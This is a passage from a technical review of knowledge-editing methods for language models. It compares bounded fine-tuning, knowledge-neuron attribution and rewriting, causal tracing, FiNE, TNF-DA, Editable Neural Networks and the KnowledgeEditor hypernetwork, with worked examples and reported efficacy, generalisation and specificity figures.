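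### Is a model with similar weights a similar model?

De Cao and colleagues object to this approach because a language model is a highly nonlinear function of its weights. A very small change to the weights may alter many outputs, and limiting the distance between the old and new weights does not directly prevent this.

Even in a single matrix, weight changes of the same total size can have very different effects on the output. Suppose an output depends on 6,400 inputs of size 0.1, and each of its weights moves by 0.0005. If every change has the sign that raises the output, the output rises by 6,400 × 0.1 × 0.0005 = 0.32. If the signs are random, the typical change is only about 0.004, which is 80 times smaller for the same weight distance. Fine-tuning produces changes whose signs make their effects add up on the edit prompt, and these effects will also tend to add up on any prompt with similar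 inputs.

De Cao and colleagues tested fine-tuning with an L∞ bound on single edits. The numbers in brackets are percentage-point differences from the same fine-tuning without a bound.

| Task and weights trained | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking, first layer | 100.0 (0.0) | 40.3 (−1.9) | 99.4 (0.0) |
| Fact-checking, all layers | 100.0 (0.0) | 83.3 (−12.3) | 94.1 (+7.1) |
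| Question answering, first layer | 81.4 (−17.2) | 72.6 (−17.2) | 92.9 (+1.4) |
| Question answering, all layers | 80.7 (−19.3) | 76.4 (−21.4) | 95.6 (+28.0) |

These results only partly support the objection. When training can change all layers, the limit clearly protects other answers, and on question answering it prevents most of the damage. But with the limit, about one edit in five fails. A weight at its limit can't move any further in that direction, so the model may still give the old answer when training stops after 100 steps. And one edit with a specificity of 95.6% would still change about 1,200 answers on the full zsRE validation set.

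The first-layer result on question answering seems to reflect a poor choice of bound. De Cao and colleagues tried five values from 0.00001 to 0.001 and selected the one with the highest sum of efficacy and specificity. That sum is 174.3, compared with 190.1 for training the same layer without a bound. A bound loose enough to have no effect on training would also have reached 190.1, so the method can probably achieve more than the reported 81% efficacy.

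Their other test looks much more damaging to the case for limiting weight changes. They trained two versions of their hypernetwork, KnowledgeEditor. One had to keep the edited model's outputs close to the original's, as measured by KL divergence, and the other had to keep the weights close in L2 distance. The L2 version succeeded on 99.1% of edits in both tasks, but its specificity was only 45.1% on fact-checking and 46.7% on question answering. The KL version's specificity was over 98% on both.

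Fact-checking has two labels, so a specificity of 45.1% means that a single edit flipped more than half of the other labels. An edit that gave its new label to every claim would flip about as many, and would also explain the L2 version's 99.0% score on rewordings. De Cao and colleagues attribute the failure to constraining the weights instead of the outputs.

This is good evidence that a small L2 distance doesn't guarantee similar behaviour, but only indirect evidence about fine-tuning. Fine-tuning follows the gradient for one fact and stops when the answer changes. The hypernetwork can learn any direction that works across many training edits, and the L2 constraint favours directions that need only a small change. The smallest change that flips a label may well be one that flips labels in general. The two methods also use different norms, and L∞ was more stable than L2 in Zhu and colleagues'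 experiments.

In De Cao and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes had a specificity of at least 92.9%, and accuracy on the task fell by less than half a percent of its original value. The severe degradation occurred in the hypernetwork. The bounded fine-tuning results therefore don't support Mitchell and colleagues, who cite these experiments as showing that limiting how far the weights move can't prevent significant degradation when fine-tuning on one example.

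Research on fine-tuning in general gives more direct evidence on weight distance. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a small network on images of digits and clothing, fine-tuned it on a new digit task in many ways, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Three measures of weight change explained between 34% and 58% of the variation in forgetting. The KL divergence between the old and new outputs on the new task explained 96% in this network and 71% in language models. Shenfeld et al. did not test the L∞ distance.

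The link between KL divergence and forgetting may be weaker in other settings. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 between the two in language models, which corresponds to about 27% of the variation, and a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. In editing, replacing a fact that the model is confident about requires a large change in output on the edit prompt, whatever the method, so a limit on output changes has to apply to other prompts.

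### Limiting changes in output

Mitchell and colleagues use such a limit in a baseline they call FT+KL. It adds a penalty to the fine-tuning loss:

$$-\log p_{\theta}(o^{*} \mid x) \; + \; \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x') \,\|\, p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x')\big).$$

Here x is the edit prompt, x′ is a random unrelated prompt, and λ sets the penalty's strength. At each step, the original and edited models both process x′, and the loss rises as their outputs diverge. The weights can move any distance as long as these outputs stay similar. The original model's outputs serve as the reference, so x′ doesn't need a correct answer.

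FT+KL needs other prompts during editing, whereas FT+L needs only the original weights. Mitchell and colleagues call FT+KL an "oracle" because they give it access to the training set. In their tests, the penalty tended to reduce damage but also to make edits less successful. Choosing the prompts at random is another weakness, because a random sample will seldom include another Seattle landmark when the edit is about the Space Needle.

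The penalty also has no effect on the first step, because the two models are still identical. The KL divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is zero too. The penalty can pull the outputs back only after they have moved, so it would not affect an edit that succeeds in a single step, as most of De Cao and colleagues' question-answering edits did.

For small changes, a limit on outputs is itself a kind of weight distance, but one that counts some directions more than others. Write Δ for the change in the weights. The KL divergence is then approximately

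$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta^{\top} F \, \Delta,$$

where F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how sensitive the outputs are to each direction in the weights. Suppose one weight has a sensitivity of 100 and another 0.01. Moving the first by 0.1 costs 0.5, and moving the second by the same amount costs 0.00005. An L2 or L∞ bound treats these two moves as equal.

Zhu and colleagues derived the same kind of expression from their original condition on the loss. Computing F exactly took too much computation, so they tried a rough version of the expression, computed over batches of 128 examples. It did no better than the L∞ bound.

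CrispEdit returns to this idea with a better approximation. Ikram and colleagues minimize the loss on the edits while keeping the loss on a reference dataset nearly unchanged, which is close to the condition Zhu and colleagues wanted. They avoid a soft penalty because it needs careful tuning and takes a lot of computation when the reference data far outnumber the edits. Instead, they use Wikipedia text to estimate once which directions of weight change most affect the reference loss, then remove those directions from every gradient step. The estimate needs only about 100 reference samples and can be reused for later edits.

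After 3,000 zsRE edits to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, 80.5% of CrispEdit's edits succeeded when the prompt set up a question-answering task, compared with 46.8% for plain fine-tuning. The model scored 73.5 on school mathematics before editing, 76.0 after CrispEdit and 50.0 after plain fine-tuning. Ikram and colleagues did not include fine-tuning with an L∞ bound (FT+L) in this comparison, so it is unclear how much of the gain a well-tuned FT+L would have achieved.

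## Knowledge neurons: locating and rewriting units

Bounded fine-tuning limits how far each weight can move, but it can still change every weight in the trained layer. The knowledge neurons method (KN) instead rewrites only a few MLP units. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) claims that a handful of units in BERT express any given fact. BERT has 36,864 MLP units, 3,072 in each of its 12 blocks, and KN picks out about four per fact. If the claim is right, rewriting those units should change the fact and little else.

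### Scoring the units

Dai and colleagues test whether BERT knows a fact with a fill-in-the-blank prompt, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", and they examine the units at the position of the blank. Let w̄ be a unit's activation on this prompt, and let P(w) be the probability of the correct answer if the unit's activation were w instead. The unit's attribution score is

$$\mathrm{Attr} = \bar{w} \int_{0}^{1} \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w})}{\partial w} \, d\alpha.$$

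As α goes from 0 to 1, the activation rises from zero to its actual value, and the integral adds up the slope of the probability along the way. This technique is called integrated gradients. Using only the slope at the actual activation would be simpler, but once an answer is nearly certain, that slope is close to zero even for a unit the answer depends on.

Suppose a unit has an activation of 4 on the Ireland prompt, and the probability of "Dublin" is 12% with the unit switched off. As the activation rises, the probability and its slope change like this:

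| Activation | Probability of "Dublin" | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.500 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.210 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.035 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 0.005 |

The last slope times the activation is only 0.02, which wrongly suggests that the unit hardly matters. Dai and colleagues approximate the integral by a sum over m evenly spaced activations:

$$\mathrm{Attr} \approx \frac{\bar{w}}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial P(\tfrac{k}{m}\bar{w})}{\partial w}.$$

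With four steps this gives (4/4) × (0.500 + 0.210 + 0.035 + 0.005) = 0.75. With 20 steps, the number Dai and colleagues use, it gives 0.86. The exact integral is 0.88, the difference between 99.8% and 12%. If only one unit's activation varies, its exact score always equals how much the answer's probability would fall if the unit were off.

In practice the scores are probably less exact than that. Dai and colleagues needed 13.3 seconds for a fact with nine prompts, but taking 20 steps for each unit separately would require over six million runs of the model. They presumably scaled many units together and computed all the slopes at once, which would make each unit's score its share of a joint effect.

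### Keeping the units that prompts share

For each prompt, Dai and colleagues keep the units that score above 20% of the highest score. Some of these will reflect the wording more than the fact. A unit might respond to the word "capital" or to a blank at the end of a sentence. A single prompt can't separate such units from those that express the fact, so the method needs several differently worded prompts for each fact. Dai and colleagues assume that these prompts share the units that express the fact but not the units that respond to the wording.

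They therefore keep only the units that pass the first threshold on more than a set share of the prompts. They start the share at 70% and adjust it in steps of 5 percentage points until the relation averages two to five units per fact. Suppose three prompts for a fact yield the units {A, B, C}, {A, B, D} and {A, E}. At 70%, they keep only A. At 65%, they also keep B, because two of the three prompts yield it.

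The prompts come from PARAREL, a dataset with several expert-written templates for each relation. Dai and colleagues used 34 relations with at least four templates each, which gave them 253,448 prompts for 27,738 facts, or about nine per fact. Editing a fact outside these relations would require writing the rewordings first, whereas plain fine-tuning needs only the edit prompt.

The average fact had 4.13 knowledge neurons, but the procedure adjusts the threshold until the average lies between two and five, so we learn little about BERT from this number. The overlaps between facts are more informative. Two facts with the same relation share 1.23 units on average, and two facts with different relations share only 0.09. When Dai and colleagues picked the most active units instead, the overlaps were 2.85 and 1.92. Attribution therefore finds units that are fairly specific to a fact, or at least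 to a relation. Most of them are in BERT's top layers.

### Writing a new answer into a unit

Before an update, Dai and colleagues drop any unit that 10% or more of the relation's facts share. Each remaining unit has a vector v in the second MLP matrix, which it adds to the layer's output in proportion to its activation. The edit changes this vector to

$$v_{\text{new}} = v - \lambda_1 e_{\text{old}} + \lambda_2 e_{\text{new}},$$

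where e_old and e_new are the model's word embeddings for the old answer and the edit target. The multipliers are λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 8.

The edit needs no training because the direction of the change is already known. A transformer adds each layer's output to a running vector, and BERT scores possible answers roughly by the dot product of the final vector with their embeddings. Adding a word's embedding therefore raises that word's score. Suppose the embeddings of the old and new answers have length 1 and are perpendicular, and later layers pass the change on unaltered. A unit with an activation of 2 then adds 16 to the new answer's score and subtracts 2 from the old one's. On a prompt where its activation is 0.1, it adds 0.8 and subtracts 0.1, so the edit is specific only if the unit is nearly inactive on other prompts.

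The method does not check whether the answer has changed. It uses the same multipliers for every fact, but the change an edit requires depends on the unit's activation, the model's confidence and what the later layers do. Fine-tuning, by contrast, continues until the answer changes. The formula also assumes that the answer is a single word with one embedding, and Dai and colleagues leave longer answers to future work.

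### The experiments on BERT

When Dai and colleagues set a fact's knowledge neurons to zero, the probability of the correct answer fell by 29% on average. Doubling the neurons' activations raised it by 31%. Making either change to the most active units instead lowered the probability by about 1%. These are relative changes, so a 29% fall takes a probability of 60% to about 43%, and the correct answer may well still be the most probable.

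The suppression result isn't independent evidence that the units store the fact, because the method chooses units by almost the same measure that the experiment uses. A unit gets a high score if switching it off would lower the probability of the answer, and the experiment then switches it off and finds that the probability falls. The result does confirm that the approximations work.

Dai and colleagues ran a more independent test on web text, using Bing to collect sentences about each fact. The fact's knowledge neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on sentences that contained both the subject and the answer, with the answer blanked out, compared with 0.019 on sentences found by the subject alone and −0.018 on random ones. These control sentences had random words blanked out, so part of the difference may come from the kind of word that was missing. But in two sentences with the same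 missing word, the neurons for Ireland's capital had an activation of 5.77 when the sentence called Dublin "the capital and largest city of Ireland" and only 1.27 when it recommended Dublin to tourists.

A unit can influence an answer without being a good place to rewrite it. If a unit detects questions about capitals, switching it off would make "Dublin" a less likely answer for Ireland, but writing "Rome" into it would push the answer to every such question towards Rome. To test rewriting, Dai and colleagues took ten facts that BERT knew for each relation. They tried to change each answer to a random one of the same type, such as another city, by editing the fact's knowledge neurons. For comparison, they made the same edit to an equal number of random units.

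| Result of the edit | Knowledge neurons | Random units |
|---|---|---|
| Old answer no longer on top | 48.5% | 4.7% |
| New answer on top | 34.4% | 0.0% |

The choice of units clearly matters, but an efficacy of about one in three is far below that of fine-tuning, which almost always succeeds on the edit prompt. In about 14% of cases, the edit replaced the old answer with something other than the target.

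Dai and colleagues measured side effects by the rise in perplexity on other facts and judged them small. Editing random units raised perplexity by 10.1 on facts with the same relation and by 4.3 on the rest, so even edits that achieve nothing do some damage to other facts. Perplexity is a weak test of specificity, since the average may barely rise even when a few answers change completely.

They also tried to erase whole relations that often involve private information. For each relation, they found the 20 units that appeared most often among the knowledge neurons for its facts, then set those units' output vectors to zero.

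| Relation erased | Perplexity on that relation | Perplexity on other relations |
|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 → 2,996 | 120.3 → 121.6 |
| Citizenship | 28.0 → 38.3 | 143.6 → 149.5 |
| Occupation | 2,279 → 5,202 | 120.1 → 125.3 |
| Work location | 58 → 140 | 138.0 → 151.9 |

The effect is mostly confined to the chosen relation, but "erase" is too strong. For citizenship, the model's typical probability for the correct answer (the geometric mean, or one divided by the perplexity) fell from 3.6% to 2.6%. For place of birth it fell by half, but from only 0.07%, so BERT had barely learned these facts to begin with. Relying on this method to remove personal data would carry considerable risk.

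### Do the units hold facts?

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, ran the same search on grammar. They gave BERT sentences in which "this", "that", "these" or "those" had to agree with a noun, and found one unit that expresses singular and one that expresses plural. The search found the plural unit for every noun paired with "these" or "those", and the singular unit for 93% of nouns paired with "this" and 75% of those paired with "that". Switching off the plural unit also made other plural words, such as "both" and "several", less likely.

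By the measures that Dai and colleagues use, these units are as localised as the ones for facts and are in the same top layers. Yet editing them overturned at most 5.2% of BERT's choices between the grammatical and the ungrammatical word. Niu and colleagues cite similarly weak results for facts, where KN's efficacy ranged from 1.66% to 47.86% depending on the model and dataset. They also found that switching off the plural unit made "scattered" less likely, a word that can go with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but occurs more often with plurals. They conclude that MLP units store patterns of which words occur together, and that these patterns don't amount to knowledge.

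The grammar result shows that the search isn't specific to facts, but facts could still be stored in the units it finds, because a model could use the same mechanism for both. The low efficacy is a more serious problem for the method, although it could come from the crude rewriting formula rather than the choice of units.

Niu and colleagues also propose stricter tests, which they apply to ROME. After an edit changed Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL still described Rome as the capital of Italy and Ottawa as the capital of Canada when the prompt began with the city. After an edit replaced "dentist" with "lawyer" as the person to see for a toothache, the model still produced "dentist" for "tooth pain". These results show that the edits failed to generalise, but they are weaker evidence about how the model stores facts. It might store "Canada's capital is Ottawa" and "Ottawa is the capital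 of Canada" separately, having learned them from different sentences, so that editing one would leave the other intact.

In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) question the filtering step's assumption that rewordings of a fact share their knowledge neurons. They tested it in GPT-2, LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B with a consistency score, which is the number of units found for at least two prompts divided by the number found for at least one. In the example with {A, B, C}, {A, B, D} and {A, E}, two of the five units recur, so the score is 0.4.

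Three attribution methods, including the one from Dai and colleagues, all classed 42% of facts as inconsistent in GPT-2, 55% in LLaMA2 and 77% in LLaMA3. These shares depend on where Chen and colleagues put the threshold, but with Dai and colleagues' method, even the "consistent" facts in LLaMA3 had an average score of only 0.16, compared with 0.03 for the inconsistent ones. BERT may be different. Niu and colleagues needed thresholds between 52% and 81% to get two to five units per fact for six PARAREL relations, so at least a few units per fact recur across many of BERT's prompts.

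Chen and colleagues then edited the inconsistent facts in LLaMA3 with the same kind of formula as Dai and colleagues, choosing the units in three ways.

| Units edited | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those found for one prompt | 29% | 8% | 86% | 8% |
| Those found for any prompt | 29% | 33% | 66% | 93% |
| Those with high, steady scores across prompts | 29% | 29% | 80% | 14% |

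Editing the units for one prompt seldom changes the answer to its rewordings. Editing all the units for all the prompts does so more often, but it nearly doubles perplexity on ordinary text. The last row shows the paper's own method, which favours units whose scores are high on average and vary little between prompts. It achieves most of the gain in generalisation with a much smaller increase in perplexity. Efficacy is 29% in every row, so choosing units more carefully helps successful edits generalise to rewordings but doesn't make more edits succeed.

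### Does locating a fact help to edit it?

ROME uses a different method to locate facts, called causal tracing. This method adds noise to the subject of a prompt so that the model no longer gives the right answer. It then restores the original activations in a few adjacent layers and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. Meng and colleagues used the average results to decide which layer to edit.

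In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues checked whether tracing predicts editing success for individual facts. They traced 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J knew and edited each one with ROME at nine layers. They measured success as the rise in the target's probability, as a fraction of the maximum possible rise. If a fact is easiest to change where it is stored, edits should work better at layers with a strong tracing effect. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

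One reason for caution is that ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so within most layers there was little variation left to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editors, including fine-tuning with an L∞ bound, and other tasks, such as erasing or reinforcing a fact, and tracing never explained more than another 3.2% of the variation. Scores for paraphrases and neighbouring subjects showed the same pattern. Their results favour choosing a layer by trial, as the fine-tuning baselines already do.

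Hase and colleagues suggest that information about a fact builds up over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. An edit can then succeed far from where the fact is stored, so its success doesn't show where that is. This also applies to knowledge neurons, since a successful intervention on them doesn't rule out equal success elsewhere. Hase and colleagues did not test attribution to single units, but they list Dai and colleagues among those who check a location by intervening there.

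The locating methods also give different results. Dai and colleagues find facts in BERT's top layers, and Meng and colleagues find them in the middle MLP layers of GPT models. *SCAN* uses finer-grained attribution on two newer models and finds two clusters, one in shallow layers and one in middle-to-deep layers. These results need not contradict each other, since the models and methods differ, but they make it hard to speak of a single location for a fact.

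Niu and colleagues accept the findings on causal tracing but reject the broader suggestion that understanding a model's mechanism may not help people change its behaviour. They think the problem is that editors have looked only at MLP layers, when attention layers also help produce an answer. Chen and colleagues have some evidence for this. When they suppressed the strongest attention scores, the activations of a prompt's knowledge neurons fell, while those of other units hardly changed.

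Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, looked for the important layers after editing instead of before. They compared how much each layer contributed to the old and new answers before and after successful edits, using four editing methods on GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B. Attention in the middle and late layers contributed most to promoting the new answer, while attention and MLP layers together suppressed the old one. This held even for ROME, which changes only an MLP matrix, so much of its effect must pass through later attention layers.

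They then adjusted activations along these attention pathways while the model ran, without changing any weights. On 120 CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL, the method reached 93% generalisation, compared with 80% for ROME, with about the same specificity. On a set of edits about well-known entities, its average score in LLaMA2 was lower than ROME's. The best range of layers varied with the model and dataset, so finding it still took some trial and error.

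### Training the new output vectors

A KN edit can fail because it selects the wrong units or because it writes the wrong values into the units it selects. *ALOE* (2026) calls these the address problem and the write problem. The experiments on BERT could not separate the two problems because the same fixed formula was used throughout.

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Localization of Memories*, changed both how units are located and how they are rewritten. Their editor, FiNE, scores a unit by multiplying its activation by the dot product of its output vector with the vector the model uses to score a token of the old answer. The result is the unit's direct contribution to that token's score, excluding any effect through later layers. This scoring requires no gradients or rewordings of the prompt. FiNE selects the highest-scoring units for each token of the answer, about 20 per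 fact, and trains a vector to add to each unit's output weights. The loss rewards the edit target, penalises changes to the model's predictions earlier in the prompt, and discourages the model from repeating the target.

FiNE also never edits the last few layers. When Pan and colleagues removed this restriction on LLaMA-2, specificity on other facts about the same subject fell from 92.6% to 75.5%, and the model's text became much more repetitive. In BERT, most of the units KN selects are in the top layers.

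*Precise Localization of Memories* (2025), the version submitted for review, includes a test that applies FiNE's training to the units KN selects. The main results table of the final version omits this test. The next table combines its results with those of a test on random units. All figures are efficacy in percent on a set of false Wikidata facts.

| Units and change | GPT-J | LLaMA-2 | LLaMA-3 |
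|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 21.5 | 27.0 | 23.1 |
| KN's units, fixed formula | 18.1 | 21.3 | 17.1 |
| KN's units, trained vectors | 66.6 | 84.6 | 61.9 |
| Random units, trained vectors | 85.6 | 98.9 | 100.0 |
| FiNE's units, trained vectors | 99.8 | 99.9 | 100.0 |

On these models, the original KN edit is worse than no edit. Its specificity of around 80% is meaningless, as Pan and colleagues point out, because an edit that does nothing leaves everything else unchanged. Training the vectors raises efficacy by 45 to 63 points without changing which units KN selects, so much of KN's failure comes from how it rewrites those units.

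Surprisingly, random units with trained vectors work better than the units that KN selects. The comparison may be somewhat unfair, since KN may have selected fewer units. Still, it makes it very hard to argue that a successful edit shows where a fact is stored, because almost any set of units works if the vectors written into them are trained. ROME was similarly insensitive to location in these tests, succeeding on at least 96% of edits without causal tracing.

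Location matters more for generalisation. When a prompt used another name for the subject, the model gave the new answer 90% to 91% of the time after edits to the units FiNE chose, and 61% to 79% of the time after edits to random units. Choosing units well therefore helps, but not with the result that people usually take as proof that it does.

FiNE's specificity is harder to judge, because fewer than 1% of the specificity prompts in this dataset are about a different subject. On other facts about the same subject, FiNE scored between 84% and 93%, and ROME between 37% and 49%. After an edit that made the actor Jean Smart a cello teacher, the model edited by ROME gave her birthplace as the Czech Republic, while the one edited by FiNE still gave Seattle. Neighbourhood prompts would be a much harder test for FiNE, because it picks units that promote the old answer. For an Indian actor's citizenship,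 the top units in GPT-J promote words like "Delhi" and "Mumbai", and they are probably active for other Indian actors too.

In *Editing Memories Through Few Targeted Neurons*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues add noise to the whole prompt, restore one unit at a time and record how much of the answer's probability returns. In small GPT-2 models, about 1% of units had a large effect on a given fact. Facts with the same relation relied on many of the same units, and the most common unit for a relation appeared in 95% to 99% of its facts. Editing these units is therefore likely to affect other facts with that relation.

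The TNF-DA method fine-tunes only the targeted units and adds a KL penalty on prompts that combine the same relation with other, randomly chosen subjects. These prompts cover the kind of facts most at risk, which the random prompts of FT+KL seldom include. It also puts random text before the edit prompt during training, so that the model doesn't learn the new answer for only one exact input.

They tested it on 2,000 CounterFact edits to facts that GPT-2 XL had answered correctly, and counted an edit as successful only if the target became the top answer.

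| Units trained | Prompts for the KL penalty | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | Same relation | 98.5 | 87.2 | 79.4 |
| Targeted | Random | 98.5 | 88.6 | 56.9 |
| Random | Same relation | 94.5 | 66.0 | 32.1 |

Ordinary fine-tuning scored 96.8, 70.0 and 30.7 on the same measures, so TNF-DA is a large improvement. Both parts of TNF-DA contribute. Training random units greatly reduces specificity here, unlike in the tests of FiNE. One possible reason is that the loss falls more slowly, so the edit may need larger weight changes. The specificity prompts also differ, since those in CounterFact are about other subjects.

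TNF-DA trains nearly 10 million weights in GPT-2 XL, despite the "few" in the paper's title. These are the input and output weights of about 3,000 units, or 1% of the model's total. The fine-tuning baseline of Meng and colleagues trains about as many weights, all in a single MLP matrix, so TNF-DA's advantage over it can't come from changing fewer weights.

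## KnowledgeEditor: predicting the weight change

Fine-tuning and knowledge neurons work out each edit from scratch. For KnowledgeEditor (KE), De Cao and colleagues instead train a second network on many thousands of example edits, penalising it when an edit fails or changes other answers. After this training, the network can usually edit a new fact in a single step. Mazzia, Pedrani and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks*, class KE, MEND and an older method, Editable Neural Networks, as meta-learning, which means learning a procedure for learning.

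### Training the model itself to be editable

In *Editable Neural Networks*, Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020) edit a model without a separate editor. Their method (ENN) first trains the model so that a few gradient steps can change one answer and leave the others alone. Each edit then uses ordinary gradient descent, stopping as soon as the edit target is the most probable answer.

Every training step includes a practice edit. If θ stands for the weights before that edit and θ′ for the weights after it, the loss is

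$$L_{\text{base}}(\theta) + c_{\text{edit}}\, L_{\text{edit}}(\theta') + c_{\text{loc}}\, L_{\text{loc}}(\theta, \theta').$$

The first term is the loss on the model's ordinary task. The second is zero if the practice edit succeeded, and otherwise the gap in log-probability between the model's top answer and the edit target. The third is the KL divergence between the model's outputs on other inputs before and after the edit. The two constants set the relative weights of the three terms.

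Minimising the last two terms requires knowing how θ′ depends on θ. With one weight and one editing step, θ′ = θ − αL′(θ), so

$$\frac{d\theta'}{d\theta} = 1 - \alpha L''(\theta).$$

The second derivative appears because the edit already uses a first derivative. Computing such terms for a whole network takes a lot of memory.

Sinitsin and colleagues mostly tested image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they gave single test images random labels. With their best optimiser, an edit to a normally trained classifier changed its test error by 1.77 percentage points on average. Editable training cut this change to 0.86 points and barely affected the error before editing, which was 6.31% instead of 6.3%. A larger c_loc cut the change further, to 0.65 points, but raised the error before editing to 7.19%. In German–English translation, editable training more than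 halved the loss of translation quality per edit without reducing quality before editing.

Training with ENN took about 2.5 times as long as usual on CIFAR-10, even with edits confined to one part of the network. Memory is the bigger obstacle. Mitchell and colleagues explain that ENN needs activations and gradients for the entire model, even if the edit changes only the last layer, and a copy of the original model for comparison. They could not run it on models with 2.7 billion parameters or more, and *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* puts the practical limit at about 100 million. ENN worked very well on three small models in Mitchell and colleagues' tests, with an edit success of 99% on BERT and BART and 93% on distilGPT-2, a text generator with 82 million parameters.

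ENN also changes the model before anyone edits it. In one of Sinitsin and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, editable training lowered a classifier's error from 30.95% to 30.61%, so at least 170 of the 50,000 validation images received a different label. This is a drawback for someone who wants to edit a model precisely because they have already tested its predictions.

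### From the text of an edit to a weight change

KE does not change the model until there is an edit to make. Its hypernetwork takes as input the edit prompt, the model's current answer and the edit target, joined by separators. A bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that processes text token by token in both directions, encodes this input. A feed-forward network then turns the LSTM's final states into one vector h that describes the edit. Separately, the model being edited computes the ordinary fine-tuning gradient for the new answer.

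For a weight matrix W with n rows and k columns, five small networks take h as input. Two of them output vectors a and b of length k, two output vectors c and d of length n, and the last outputs a single number η. The weight change is

$$\Delta W = \sigma(\eta)\,\big( M \odot \nabla_W L + B \big), \qquad M = c\,\mathrm{softmax}(a)^{\top}, \quad B = d\,\mathrm{softmax}(b)^{\top}.$$

Here ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry, and softmax turns a vector into positive numbers that sum to 1. The mask M rescales the gradient, and the offset B can move weights even where the gradient is zero. The function σ maps η to a gate value between 0 and 1, and the matrix hardly changes when this value is near 0.

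The mask and the offset are both rank-one matrices, so the mask gives each row one factor and each column another. Take a matrix with two rows and two columns, row factors of −2 and 0, and column factors of 0.9 and 0.1. The mask is then

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -1.8 & -0.2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The mask removes the gradient's second row and gives more weight to the first column in the first row. The first row factor is negative because KE adds ΔW to the weights, and lowering the loss means moving against the gradient. But no choice of factors can keep the gradient's top-left and bottom-right entries while removing the other two, because that would take a mask of rank two.

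De Cao and colleagues accept this limit because an unrestricted mask would be far too large. The first MLP matrix in one of BERT's blocks has 3,072 × 768 weights, about 2.36 million. A full mask and a full offset would therefore require about 4.72 million outputs. The rank-one versions and the gate require only

$$2 \times (3{,}072 + 768) + 1 = 7{,}681.$$

The saving matters even more for the hypernetwork's own weights. If h had just 100 entries, a single layer that turned it into a full mask and offset for one matrix would need about 472 million weights, over four times as many as BERT has. With rank one, it would need about 0.77 million. Even so, the KE editor for BERT has 54 million parameters and the one for BART has 67 million, about half as many as the models they edit.

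### Training the editor

Let φ stand for the hypernetwork's weights, and θ′ for the model's weights after KE has added its predicted changes. For each practice edit, P is a set that contains the edit prompt and, optionally, its paraphrases, and O is a set of other inputs. De Cao and colleagues want to solve

$$\min_{\phi} \sum_{\hat{x} \in P} -\log p_{\theta'}(o^{*} \mid \hat{x}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{x' \in O} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x') \,\|\, p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x')\big) \le \varepsilon.$$

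The constraint directly limits the damage an edit does, which Zhu and colleagues found took too much computation in fine-tuning. KE does this computation once, during training, and afterwards needs only the edit.

An exact solution is out of reach, so De Cao and colleagues use Lagrangian relaxation, which replaces the constraint with a penalty of adjustable strength λ:

$$\min_{\phi} \max_{\lambda \ge 0} \;\; \sum_{\hat{x} \in P} -\log p_{\theta'}(o^{*} \mid \hat{x}) \; + \; \lambda \Big( \sum_{x' \in O} \mathrm{KL} - \varepsilon \Big).$$

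Training increases λ while the divergence is above ε, which penalizes damage to other answers more heavily. When the divergence falls below ε, training decreases λ, which gives more weight to making edits succeed. FT+KL instead uses a fixed λ that has to be chosen in advance.

Two approximations make each training step computationally feasible. De Cao and colleagues estimate the divergence on a random sample of other inputs instead of all of them. For question answering, they sum over only a few probable answers. They find these with beam search, which builds answers token by token and keeps the best partial ones.

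KE also avoids a weakness of FT+KL, whose penalty has no effect on the first step. During training, KE computes the divergence after the edit and backpropagates its gradient to the hypernetwork. The hypernetwork can therefore learn a first step that preserves other answers.

Choosing ε is difficult. A tight bound at the start might prevent the hypernetwork from making successful edits, and a loose one permits too much damage. De Cao and colleagues start with a loose bound and multiply it by 0.8 whenever more than 90% of validation edits succeed, until it reaches a small final value.

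KE must be trained before the first edit, and this training ties it to one model. Mazzia and colleagues note that KE depends on the model's initial weights. Each edit changes those weights, so the next edit starts from a model KE was not trained on. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* reports that KE fails almost completely when it makes several edits in a row. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) leaves hypernetwork editors out of its experiments because of how much training they need, but *MMKE-Bench* (2025) includes KE as a baseline in tests on models that process both images and text.

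### Results on BERT and BART

De Cao and colleagues tested KE on the same two tasks as their fine-tuning baselines. These results, in percent, are for KE trained without paraphrases.

| Task | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking (BERT) | 98.8 | 82.7 | 98.1 |
| Question answering (BART) | 94.7 | 86.5 | 98.7 |

Adding paraphrases to the training raised generalisation on fact-checking to 95.3%. Fine-tuning all layers generalised about as well but did far more damage to other labels. The improvement is impressive, but the test paraphrases were produced by machine translation. KE may have partly learned what that kind of rewording looks like, and people may phrase things differently.

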